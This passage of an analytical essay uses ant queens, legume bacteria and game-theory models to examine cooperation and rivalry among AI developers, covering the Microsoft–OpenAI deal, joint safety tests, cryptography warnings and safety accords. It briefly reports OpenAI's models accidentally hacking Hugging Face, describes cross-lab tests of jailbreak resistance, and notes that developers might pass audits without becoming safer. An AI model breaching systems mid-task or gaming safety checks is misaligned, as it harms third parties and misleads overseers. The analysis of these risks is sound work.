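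Shared reproduction is harder to judge. Microsoft can grow when OpenAI does because it owns part of the company. In October 2025 Nadella told investors that the two companies "continue to benefit mutually from each other's growth", according to AllMind's *Q1 2026 Microsoft Corp Earnings Call*. But Microsoft's stake had fallen to about 25 per cent by June 2026, mainly because OpenAI issued shares to new investors.

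Microsoft's accounts show how weak this link is, because Microsoft reported a large profit from its investment in OpenAI although OpenAI had not made a profit. OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025, and in the next quarter the investment increased it by $7.6 billion. Most of the gain for the year came from the October reorganisation, which reduced Microsoft's share of OpenAI but raised the recorded value of what it kept.

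The cap on revenue sharing could also increase competition. Suppose either company could sell an AI service that costs $60 to provide to a customer who will pay $100. Those two figures are invented, but OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is about 25 per cent. The example leaves out any profit Microsoft makes by renting computers to OpenAI.

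| Who makes the sale | Microsoft's gain before the cap | Microsoft's gain after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $25 | $10 |
| Microsoft, with its own model | $40 | $40 |

Before OpenAI's payments reach the cap, Microsoft receives $20 of OpenAI's revenue and a quarter of the remaining $20 profit, for a total of $25. Afterwards it receives only a quarter of the full $40, or $10. Microsoft would make the full $40 by taking the sale from OpenAI, a gain of $15 before the cap and $30 after it, so its financial incentive to compete doubles.

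OpenAI has even less reason to hold back. It owns no significant stake in Microsoft, so its profit weight towards Microsoft is close to 0. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's technology, but that ended in April 2026. OpenAI now gains much less from Microsoft's growth, while Microsoft still gains directly from OpenAI's. Overall, shared reproduction has weakened too, although Microsoft's part of it no longer depends on whether OpenAI reaches AGI.

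### Is this just an ordinary contract?

A simpler explanation is that two companies signed a contract and renegotiated it when their circumstances changed. In 2019 OpenAI needed money and computers on a scale that few companies besides Microsoft would supply. By 2026 Amazon and Google were competing for OpenAI's business, and Microsoft could choose between several developers' models. Each company used its stronger position to remove terms it disliked. OpenAI gained access to other clouds, while Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share and became free to build competing models.

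The economist Oliver Williamson argued that when a company invests in something useful only to one partner, that partner can later demand better terms. No contract can foresee every such dispute, so companies either renegotiate or merge. Microsoft warns investors that "many of these partners compete with us" and that its alliances may end early or need new terms. Williamson's argument explains the timing of the agreement's changes better than biology does, because cells do not negotiate or plan ahead.

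Biology is more useful for judging whether the partners are becoming one. It warns against treating every dispute as a sign that they are separating, since mitochondria and nuclei have conflicting interests in a union that neither can leave. It also suggests looking at how each partner gains. Pollen benefits nuclear genes but not mitochondrial ones. In a similar way, a sale on Amazon's cloud benefits OpenAI fully but gives Microsoft only a share of revenue and profit, with no cloud business. (This comparison is an inference, and economists could reach the same conclusion by looking at the contract.)

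The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI differs most clearly from the one that produced mitochondria in what each partner can do alone. The ancestor of the mitochondrion lost its ability to live alone, whereas since 2023 Microsoft has gained the ability to train frontier models, and OpenAI has gained other suppliers and distributors. Both companies are paying to acquire these abilities while their trade with each other grows. If the partnership were becoming a merger, we would expect the abilities to disappear, or at least to become too expensive to rebuild.

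## Can rivals cooperate for a time without merging?

Microsoft and OpenAI have traded profitably while each became better able to manage without the other. Rivals with much less to offer one another sometimes cooperate too. In some ant species, for example, unrelated queens share a new nest during the weeks when they are most likely to die. In most of these species, the queens later fight until one is left.

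The queens' behavior suggests two conditions for a temporary alliance between rivals that, like AI developers, are alike but unrelated. The rivals must face a danger that they are more likely to survive together, and it must be unclear who would win if they later fought. Anthropic and OpenAI have cooperated several times since 2025, mostly when they had to give up little to do so.

### Why queens share a nest

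*Cooperation among unrelated individuals* (Bernasconi and Strassmann, 1999) describes how queens found colonies together in about a dozen genera of ants. Young queens from many colonies fly out to mate, then land, shed their wings and dig burrows. Relatives are unlikely to find one another, so queens who join up are nearly always unrelated. In most of these species, the queens seal themselves in and raise the first workers on their own body fat and wing muscles. Two queens have two sets of reserves, so they can raise more workers than one.

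A new ant colony needs workers quickly because neighbouring colonies steal young ants from one another's nests. In fire ants, these raids can destroy over 90 per cent of new nests before they produce queens and males. One-queen colonies did better when researchers added workers shortly before the raids. Predators, hunger and disease kill many other new colonies. In many species, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to found a colony alone succeed, according to *Non-kin Cooperation in Ants* (2021).

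In the black garden ant, groups of two to five unrelated queens start 18 to 25 per cent of colonies. Aron and Deneubourg (2020), in *Colony co-founding in ants is an active process by queens*, tested whether these queens meet by chance. They put two, four or eight queens in a dish with two identical empty chambers and checked a day later. If each queen had picked a chamber at random, all of them would have ended up together in 50 per cent of the trials with two queens, 12.5 per cent with four and under 1 per cent with eight. In the trials where every queen took shelter, they all ended up together in 91, 78 and 76 per cent.

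Queens therefore seem to seek each other out, and Aron and Deneubourg think that joint nests are a minority in nature because queens seldom meet. However, the dish was probably far more crowded than a field, and in an earlier experiment, queens offered a choice between an empty chamber and an occupied one showed no preference.

### Which queen survives

Once the first workers can fetch food, a queen no longer needs her partner and gains a great deal by having the colony to herself, while queens that lose the contest for it leave no descendants.

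*Fecundity determines the outcome of founding queen associations in ants* measured the benefit of sharing and the odds in the fight. Black garden ant colonies with two queens produced their first worker sooner than colonies with one, and then added workers about 1.7 times as fast. Because that is less than double, sharing did not increase the number of workers per queen. But the surviving queen inherits all the workers, including her rival's.

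Larger queens tend to lay more eggs, so earlier studies could not tell whether size or fertility decided the winner. The researchers made 35 pairs of queens that differed in fertility but not in size, and 33 that differed in size but not in fertility. They gave every pair workers from other colonies, so that no worker could favour her own mother. One queen died in 28 of the pairs that differed in fertility, and the more fertile queen survived in 21 of those (75 per cent). In the pairs that differed in size, the larger queen survived in 17 of 27 (63 per cent), which could easily have been chance. Nobody saw who started the fights, and some of the less fertile queens may have been in poorer health.

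In another experiment, queens chose between two tethered partners, and the chosen queens later laid fewer eggs than the rejected ones. Queens may prefer partners they can beat, but the stress of joining a partner and then losing her could also have made the chosen queens lay fewer eggs.

### When joining pays

Suppose a colony with one queen survives with probability 0.10 and a colony with two survives with probability 0.30 (these figures are invented). Only one queen can inherit the shared colony. If p is a queen's chance of winning the fight, she should join when

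p × 0.30 > 0.10

She therefore needs at least a one-in-three chance of winning.

| Stronger queen's chance of winning | Stronger queen's chance of a colony | Weaker queen's chance of a colony | Should the weaker queen join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | No |
| 75% | 0.225 | 0.075 | No |

In every row, the stronger queen gains by joining, but in the last two rows the weaker queen would do better alone. If neither can tell which is stronger, each has an expected chance of 0.15 in every row, and both should join. Not knowing who will win can therefore make an alliance possible even when the fight will be very uneven.

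The danger outside matters just as much. If raids were rarer and a lone queen's chance rose to 0.20 while a pair's stayed at 0.30, evenly matched queens would each have only a 0.15 chance if they joined, so both should stay alone. Fire ants seem to respond to this danger. When researchers released more queens into an area, which normally means more raiding later, the queens formed larger groups than random encounters would produce.

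### Competition before the fight

Queens rarely attack each other before the workers appear, but Bernasconi and Strassmann found plenty of evidence that they compete. Queens in several species eat one another's eggs, and each raises fewer workers in a group than she would alone. In one field experiment, fire ant nests with ten queens produced fewer workers in total than nests with one.

A queen might also gain by contributing less, as another invented example shows. Suppose she saves some of her reserves for the fight. The shared colony's chance of survival falls from 0.30 to 0.27, but her chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent, so her chance of ending up with a colony rises from 0.15 to about 0.16. If both queens do this, the colony's chance of survival falls to 0.24 and each queen's chance of ending up with it falls to 0.12. They lose part of the benefit of cooperation, but each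 is still better off than she would be alone.

Fire ants fit part of this account. A queen loses less weight when she has a partner, which suggests that she puts less of her body into the young. When the two differ more in size, the larger queen loses less weight and so does the pair as a whole, so evenly matched queens contribute most. But when researchers changed how much weight queens lost, for instance by feeding them differently, the queens that lost less were no more likely to survive. Large queens may contribute less and win more often, but not win because they contribute less.

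### Queens that stay together for life

The California harvester ant is an exception to the usual fight between queens. In most places its queens start nests alone, but in some populations unrelated queens start a nest together and keep sharing it after the colony matures.

Shaffer, Sasaki and colleagues (2016), in *The foundress's dilemma*, collected queens from a sharing population and a solitary one. They set up 30 groups of six queens from the sharing population and 19 groups in which one of the six came from the solitary population, then watched the nests for 60 days. Groups with an outsider did no worse than the others, and both populations included aggressive queens, so comparing queens by origin gave no clear answer.

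The researchers then sorted the queens by behaviour. Aggressive queens outlived their peaceful nestmates, and in 15 of the 27 nests with fighting the most aggressive queen was the last one alive. But groups with no aggressive queen lasted longer than the others. Aggression therefore helped a queen against her nestmates but harmed her group. This evidence would be stronger if the researchers had planned this sorting from the start.

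Shaffer and colleagues put these results into a computer model in which neighbouring colonies also competed. Peaceful queens took over the population only if each colony competed with others over a large enough area, and the area needed was smaller where colonies were crowded. The model assumed that colonies with more queens, up to six, were stronger competitors. In the field, the site where queens shared nests had 11.9 colonies per hectare, and the other site had 9.1. This fits the model, but a comparison of two sites cannot rule out other causes.

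Harvester ant queens also help one another beyond the first few weeks. *Cooperation among unrelated ant queens provides persistent growth and survival benefits* reports a ten-month experiment that began with 30 colonies of each size.

| Queens at the start | Colonies alive after ten months | Average time to reach ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 30 | 184 days |
| 2 | 20 of 30 | 102 days |
| 4 | 26 of 30 | 70 days |

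A colony counted as surviving if at least one queen survived, so larger groups had an advantage from numbers alone. But this explains only part of the difference. If each queen had independently had a lone queen's one-in-ten chance of survival, 19 per cent of the two-queen colonies and 34 per cent of the four-queen colonies would have survived. In fact, 67 and 87 per cent did.

Larger groups are not always better. *Efficient Allocation of Labor Maximizes Brood Development* compared harvester ant nests with one, three, six and nine queens. No lone queen lived past day 33 or raised a worker. Groups of three and six raised more workers per queen than groups of nine, whose queens were more often idle.

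Part of the benefit comes from saving energy. In *Cooperation by harvester ant queens brings direct energetic benefits during colony founding*, Clark, Fox and colleagues (2025) found that paired queens used energy at 86 per cent of the rate of lone queens, after allowing for body weight. But pairs still needed 1.5 times the energy in their stored fat to last until workers emerged, so these queens must leave the nest to find food. If the saving lasted throughout that period, a lone queen would need about 1.7 times the energy in her stored fat and would have to make more of these risky trips (an inference from the two figures).

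Energy savings alone cannot explain why some populations share nests, because pairs from the solitary population saved just as much. Crowding may explain the difference. Combined, the studies suggest that unrelated rivals can stay together if they remain useful to one another and if groups that fight internally lose out to groups that don't.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first major one of its kind between laboratories. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards so they would not interfere with the tests.

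OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of hard factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Each company published some results that favoured its rival, which suggests that they took the exercise seriously.

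Both companies could gain from testing each other's models, because a company's own tests may miss faults its researchers have not thought of. Each gave up little. They tested only models that were already public, and OpenAI used Claude through the same kind of connection that paying customers use. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had replaced its tested models with GPT-5. Neither company had to show the other an unreleased model, which would have revealed more about who was ahead. In this they resembled queens who share a nest but hold something back, though this comparison is an inference.

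Anthropic and OpenAI were also in dispute that summer. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that on 1 August Anthropic announced it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service, and OpenAI called its use of Claude standard industry practice. But according to The American Bazaar, Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety evaluations and for comparing models. Companies can keep cooperating in one area while they fight over another, which is harder for two queens sharing a burrow.

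### A joint warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, the two companies jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had told the US government, were withholding their methods, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. These standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

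Part of the danger was that others might find the same weaknesses and use them. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". In July, when the danger was smaller, Anthropic had published alone. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use.

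It is unclear how much either company gave up in December. The first to publish the methods would have received credit for a major discovery, but would also have exposed its own and its customers' systems, so each may have had reason to stay silent whatever the other did. They also consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, so they may have needed little trust in each other. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and two other companies had joined them in supporting the government's call for a faster change of standards. The episode is good evidence that rivals can act together when their interests coincide, but only weak evidence that they would make sacrifices for one another.

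Other joint actions in 2026 followed a shared danger or a shared competitor. In August, AI companies signed a letter on cyber defence after several security breaches, including an accidental hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The frontier companies also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some work and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases, but neither was stopping.

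In July, the two companies had called for closer scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers cannot withdraw such models or update their safeguards after release. But Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies selling closed models would benefit from the scrutiny, and that critics feared rules that would protect the largest companies from competition. An alliance can help its members while harming outsiders, as when two queens raise workers together and those workers rob a neighboring nest.

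### What would end an alliance between labs?

Once the colony has its first workers, the second queen is unnecessary and the colony is worth fighting over. Any comparison with AI developers is an inference, but the closest equivalent might be a system that can do most of a laboratory's research without human help. A developer with such a system would need less from other laboratories. If the system also improved quickly, being the first to have one would be worth much more.

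If one developer pulled clearly ahead, that would remove the doubt about who will win. This is like moving from the first row of the table to the last, where the weaker side should leave. A developer falling behind would have less reason to share anything that helps the leader, and the leader might see little left to gain from sharing. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues is consistent with this, since teams in it take more risks when they know something about their positions than when they know nothing.

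An alliance can also end because the danger has passed. Once Anthropic, OpenAI and most other organisations have changed their cryptography, the two companies will have less reason to coordinate on it but no new reason to attack each other. Cooperation against a single danger may therefore end quietly, and is less likely to end in conflict than cooperation over the race itself.

### Cooperation with a known end

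Game theorists study such problems with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose two developers decide every month whether to share their safety research, and that each gains 3 points if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, it gains 0 and the other gains 5.

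If both rivals know that month twelve is the last, neither has a reason to share in that month, because the other can't reward sharing or punish withholding afterwards. Both therefore expect no sharing in month twelve whatever happens in month eleven, so they have no reason to share in month eleven either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so they never start sharing.

Cooperation can last if the end is uncertain. Let w be the chance each month that another month will follow. Suppose each developer shares until the other withholds and then never shares again. Sharing throughout is worth 3 ÷ (1 − w) on average, and withholding from the first month is worth 5 + w ÷ (1 − w). Sharing is at least as good when w is ½ or more. But if both can foresee a month after which w will stay below ½, that month has the same effect as a known end, and cooperation again fails from the start.

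People do not usually behave this strictly. In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that players can keep cooperating until near the end if each sees even a small chance that the other will always return cooperation. In experiments that Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986, students who played many ten-round games learned to cooperate until close to the last round, but with more experience they began to defect earlier. Developers that have been through several short alliances might also learn to defect earlier.

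Ant queens raise workers together even though a fight nearly always follows, because the work is not a pure prisoner's dilemma. A queen who does no work will probably lose the colony she hopes to inherit, so most of her effort benefits her whether or not her partner returns it. Cooperation among AI developers probably also lasts longer when each company benefits from its own effort regardless of what its rivals do. Replacing weak cryptography benefits a company at once, so rivals can cooperate on it until the last day. Delaying a model in the hope that a rival will delay its next one depends on the rival reciprocating later, so that cooperation is likely to fail first as the end approaches.

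### Contracts and the loser's share

Queens cannot promise each other anything, and the loser dies. A developer that loses a race may still have customers, staff and useful technology, and it could have signed a contract beforehand that entitles it to part of the winner's gains.

In the table row where the stronger queen wins 70 per cent of fights, the weaker queen has a 0.09 chance of a colony if she joins and 0.10 if she doesn't, so she should stay alone. If the two could agree that the winner would give the loser a tenth of the colony's value, the weaker queen could expect 0.102, slightly more than she would have alone, and the stronger queen 0.198. If the stronger queen won 75 per cent of fights, the loser's share would have to rise to about a sixth for the weaker queen to do as well as she would alone, but the stronger queen could still expect 0.20, twice what she would have alone.

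With a contract of this kind, the two sides can cooperate even if they know who will win, as long as their combined expected payoff is higher together (0.30 here) than apart (0.20). But the winner has to pay after it has won, when it no longer needs the loser, so someone must still be able to enforce the contract then. As with the windfall clause, a very powerful winner might be able to avoid paying.

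## Can developers enforce safety by choosing partners and punishing defectors?

Legumes get nitrogen from unrelated bacteria that could take the plants' food and give nothing back. The plants admit only some kinds of bacteria, and they cut supplies to those that fail to provide nitrogen. Neither method requires kinship, a contract or a merger, so both might suit AI developers that intend to remain competitors.

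A plant saves food when it stops feeding a useless partner, but a company that punishes a rival may end up worse off. Governments, customers and insurers are in a position more like the plant's, but they seldom see what happens inside a developer. The main voluntary arrangements also carry no fixed penalty.

### Choosing before, punishing after

Partner choice happens before or during an exchange, when an organism picks better partners and leaves worse ones. Sanctions come later, after a partner has failed to cooperate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Nitrogen Fixation in the Legume–Rhizobia Symbiosis* (Fujita, Aoki and Kawaguchi, 2014) separates the two at the point when bacteria called rhizobia infect the legume. Receptors in the root recognise chemical signals from suitable bacteria before infection. Once inside, the bacteria live in small swellings called nodules, and the plant can respond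 to the nitrogen they supply.

The plant cannot tell from the signals how much nitrogen a bacterium will provide. In *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation*, Daubech, Remigi and colleagues (2017) gave mimosa plants equal amounts of two strains that differed only in a gene needed to fix nitrogen and in harmless fluorescent labels. Both strains formed the same number of nodules, so partner choice had not separated them. In shared nodules, the two strains were about equally numerous on day 14. A difference appeared about three weeks after infection, and by day 35 fixers outnumbered non-fixers about 80 to 1. The non-fixers had died inside the plant's cells while fixers in neighbouring cells survived.

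A developer's published safety policy is like the bacterium's signal, because outsiders can read it before they decide to cooperate but can judge the developer's conduct only later. (This comparison is an inference.)

### What a plant does to a partner that stops delivering

In 2003 Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested whether soybeans punish rhizobia that don't fix nitrogen. They replaced the nitrogen in the air around a normally cooperative strain with argon, which cut its nitrogen fixation to 1 per cent of normal, according to UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria*. Because the cooperating and non-cooperating bacteria were the same strain, genetic differences could not explain any difference in how the two groups fared.

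The researchers compared whole plants, the two halves of a single root system, and individual nodules. In each comparison, the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that could. Their nodules also received less oxygen, which may be how the plant limited their reproduction.

In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in a relative of alfalfa. They gave one group of plants mutant bacteria that could not fix nitrogen. A second group had normal bacteria but nitrogen-free air. A third had normal bacteria and ordinary air, but so much fertiliser that the plants no longer needed nitrogen from the bacteria.

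The nodules in all three groups lost much of their pink colour, which comes from a protein that carries oxygen. Starch filled the nodules that contained mutant bacteria, which suggests the plant was storing carbon it would otherwise have passed to the bacteria. Across the treatments, 176 proteins typical of healthy nodules became scarcer. Another 117 proteins that plants normally keep at low levels in nodules became more abundant, and many of these are used in defence.

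The fertilised plants suppressed bacteria that had not defected, so a plant's response depends on its needs as well as its partners' behaviour. It also depends on the alternatives. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which plants cut off mediocre bacteria when better ones were available but tolerated them when the others were worse.

It is less certain how much these changes harm the bacteria. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* points out that in *Medicago*, nitrogen-fixing bacteria can no longer multiply, and only undifferentiated bacteria in the nodule can. It also cites studies of soybean and *Medicago* in which bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced as well as those that could. The soybean experiment is the better evidence for sanctions because it measured reproduction directly.

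Sanctions can preserve a partnership without eliminating cheating. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that wild lupines often have several strains in one nodule, where a cheat may escape sanctions by living beside a better partner. In Fujita and colleagues' model, cheats and cooperators can persist together when the burdens and benefits of fixing nitrogen are similar.

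### When control pays the host

Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, modelled when a host gains from controlling its microbes. Hosts can put resources into feeding microbes and into control, which favours the more helpful ones. Microbes can help the host, but this slows their own growth. Control uses the host's resources and also slightly reduces the number of microbes, including the helpful ones. In the standard model, 5 per cent of the microbes in each new host come from outside, and most of these are unhelpful.

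Without host control, cooperation collapsed when microbes went through many generations in one host's lifetime, because cheats had longer to outgrow the rest. A long host lifetime helped cooperation when hosts had control, because they had more time to favour helpful microbes. When host and microbe lifetimes were similar, control evolved only if the microbes were not closely related, since selection already favoured helping among close relatives and control added little.

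Control stopped benefiting hosts in two situations. If no microbes arrived from outside, all the microbes became helpful, and hosts that spent resources on control did worse than hosts that didn't. Control then disappeared, and so did cooperation. Control also failed if microbes could keep the trait that the host monitored while giving the host less help.

Sharp and Foster tested the theory on flagella, the tails that bacteria use to swim. Animal immune systems detect flagella, and bacteria that live in animals tend to have lost them, even though swimming can help a bacterium stay in the gut. This fits the theory, although a comparison of species cannot rule out other reasons for the loss.

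AI auditors could face both problems, though this is an inference from the model. A developer might learn to pass a particular test without becoming safer. After several quiet years, companies and governments might stop paying for inspections because inspectors seemed to find nothing.

### A condition for restraint

Suppose a developer gains G by breaking a safety commitment, somebody detects the breach with probability p, and the developer then loses L. Breaking the commitment is worth G − p × L on average, so the developer does better to keep it when

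p × L > G

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. If a developer gains $2 billion by skipping a set of tests and loses $5 billion if caught (invented figures), the chance of detection must exceed 40 per cent to deter it.

The condition assumes that detection always leads to punishment. If those who could punish do so only with probability a, it becomes

p × a × L > G

With a at one-half, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80 per cent.

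For a plant, a is close to 1. Suppose it feeds a nodule 10 units of carbon and receives nitrogen worth 15. If the nitrogen stops, the plant saves 10 units by no longer feeding the nodule and loses nothing. It would stop feeding the nodule even if this had no effect on how other bacteria behaved.

Suppose five developers share safety research and one of them cuts corners. Any of the other four could exclude it, but the one that did would lose access to its research, a loss of 2. The warning to everyone else would be worth 1 to each of the four. Together they would gain 4 and lose 2, but the one that acted would lose 1 overall, so each would prefer that another do it.

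Some punishments do benefit the punisher. A developer that persuades customers or regulators to turn against a rival may win its business. That makes punishment more likely, but it also rewards false accusations. If a developer that keeps its commitments still suffers the loss with probability f, it avoids only the difference by behaving well, and the condition becomes

(p × a − f) × L > G

In the $5 billion example, suppose a developer that cheats loses the money 60 per cent of the time and an honest one loses it 30 per cent of the time. Honesty then saves only $1.5 billion on average, less than the $2 billion gain from cheating. To deter cheating, competitors therefore need a neutral way to establish what happened.

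### What happens in models of a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models punishment in a race between pairs of developers. A safe developer gives up 1 unit of payoff per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one gives up nothing and moves at speed s, but risks a disaster that wipes out its own payoff. The pair divides a benefit of 4 each round, and the winner gets a prize of 10,000. The race takes about 100 rounds at speed 1. The population has 100 developers, who tend to copy those that do better.

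If s is 1.5, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent and the small payments are ignored, two safe developers share the prize and earn 50 each per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and would earn 75 each, but the risk halves this to 37.5, so both would be better off safe. But when an unsafe developer meets a safe one, it takes the whole prize, worth 75 per round after allowing for the risk, and the safe one gets none of it, so unsafe behaviour spreads. At this speed, the same conflict between individual and common interest exists whenever the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent.

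Copying an opponent's last move, which can sustain cooperation in other repeated games, does not help here because the unsafe developer still reaches the prize first. Small fines do not help either. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the basic model, includes a chance in each round that someone exposes an unsafe developer, who then loses that round's earnings. Han and colleagues found that this loss did not change their results. The loss, L in the condition for restraint, is at most 4 in a round, while the prize is worth 100.

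Slowing down developers that act unsafely works better. Han and colleagues added developers that always act safely and give up some of their own speed to slow an opponent after it makes an unsafe move. The table applies their formula to the case where both sides lose the same amount of speed and s is 1.5.

| Speed each side loses | Punisher's speed | Cheat's speed | Risk above which punishers tend to replace cheats |
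|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 1.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

In the middle rows, the punisher still loses the race to the cheat. Punishers can spread anyway because two of them share the prize and never need to punish each other. But when there are no cheats, safe developers that never punish do just as well, so they can replace the punishers by chance, and then cheats can return. Sharp and Foster's hosts lost control of their microbes for a similar reason.

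Rewards were less effective than punishment against cheats over most of the range. A developer that speeds up safe partners to its own disadvantage does worse than one that accepts such help and gives none, so rewarders stay rare. But strong punishment can suppress fast development even where the risk is low and everyone would benefit from speed, and rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

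*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) adds the option of agreeing in advance to act safely, with punishment for those who break the agreement. Someone must still notice the breach and accept any losses from responding.

People may also respond less to the size of a loss than the condition for restraint implies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which the maximum chance of a private setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players in the two higher-risk groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose unsafe development. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. The 338 participants in the analysis were not running companies, but the result gives reason to doubt that larger penalties alone would stop a race once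 it had begun.

Customers can also punish an unsafe developer by refusing to buy. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, modelled users who follow recommendations from journalists and other commentators. If commentators investigate properly, users avoid unsafe products, and a developer gains from being safe whenever its sales are worth more than the cost of safety. If commentators do not investigate and are wrong with probability w, and regulators do nothing, the condition that follows from the model's payoffs is

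(1 − 2w) × value of sales > cost of safety

If sales are worth 4 and safety costs 1, careless recommendations still work if they are wrong less than 37.5 per cent of the time. Commentators also need a reason to investigate. They have one when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the reputation they would lose by an error, exceeds the cost of investigating. That loss includes the credit they would have earned for being right. The same applies to safety auditors, provided that somebody eventually discovers their mistakes.

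Not all experiments with language models support making users' trust conditional. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) found that simulated developers and regulators tended to defect when users' trust was conditional and behaved better when users trusted them fully. This is weak evidence about real companies, since the models were playing roles in a game.

### A punishment that also helps the punisher

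Han and colleagues assumed that a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies and assumes that a disaster ends both companies' profits. Each company can at any time set its speed anywhere from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger until the more capable company gets ahead of safety research. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls by less with its rival's, so both earn more if they advance together.

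Suppose racing side by side would raise each company's profit by 8 per cent a year, and g is 0.75. If both kept pace with safety instead, their profits would grow by 6 per cent. They would give up 2 percentage points of growth, so both do better by pacing themselves if getting ahead of safety brings a constant risk of disaster above about 2 per cent a year. (The figures are invented, but the threshold follows from the model's formulas.)

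Each company must also have no reason to break away. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a company that falls behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides when to pause. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.

A follower that catches up punishes the leader by reducing its profit. Catching up also raises the follower's own profit and adds no danger, because the risk depends only on the more capable company. The follower therefore gains by punishing, as a plant does when it cuts off a useless partner (this comparison is an inference). The threat works only if the follower can catch up and notices the breach in time. When new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period, a company can build a larger lead before its rival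 responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

The model leaves out a single decisive prize that would make even a short lead valuable. Most other models of AI races include one, but *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that real development need not follow that pattern. Restraint enforced by rivals is therefore more plausible if AI progress stays visible and no early lead is permanent.

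### Who can see, and what can they withhold?

The table lists the main arrangements as of early December 2026. "None known" means that there is no public record of a penalty.

| Arrangement | Who observes | What they can withhold | Penalties so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, as far as others share information | Membership and shared warnings | None known |
| White House Accord | Each company's safety team, board and chosen auditor | The auditor's approval | None known |
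| METR's reviews of Anthropic | METR, with access that Anthropic grants | A favourable review | Public criticism |
| Anthropic's training delay | Mainly Anthropic | Nothing, because the delay was voluntary | None |
| US government action in June 2026 | Federal agencies | Legal permission to supply a model | Two models withdrawn for 19 days |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum funds safety research and develops common practices. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in models. The Forum is closer to partner choice than to sanctions, since its members can decide whom to admit.

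A member excluded for cutting corners would stop receiving warnings about threats, so its models might become more dangerous to everyone, including the companies that excluded it. A plant does not face this problem, because a starved bacterium poses little further threat to it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more detailed commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now represented by SpaceX) and Nvidia signed it in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

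These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing them. The Accord may therefore raise p in the condition for restraint but, apart from embarrassment, leave L close to zero. That could change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

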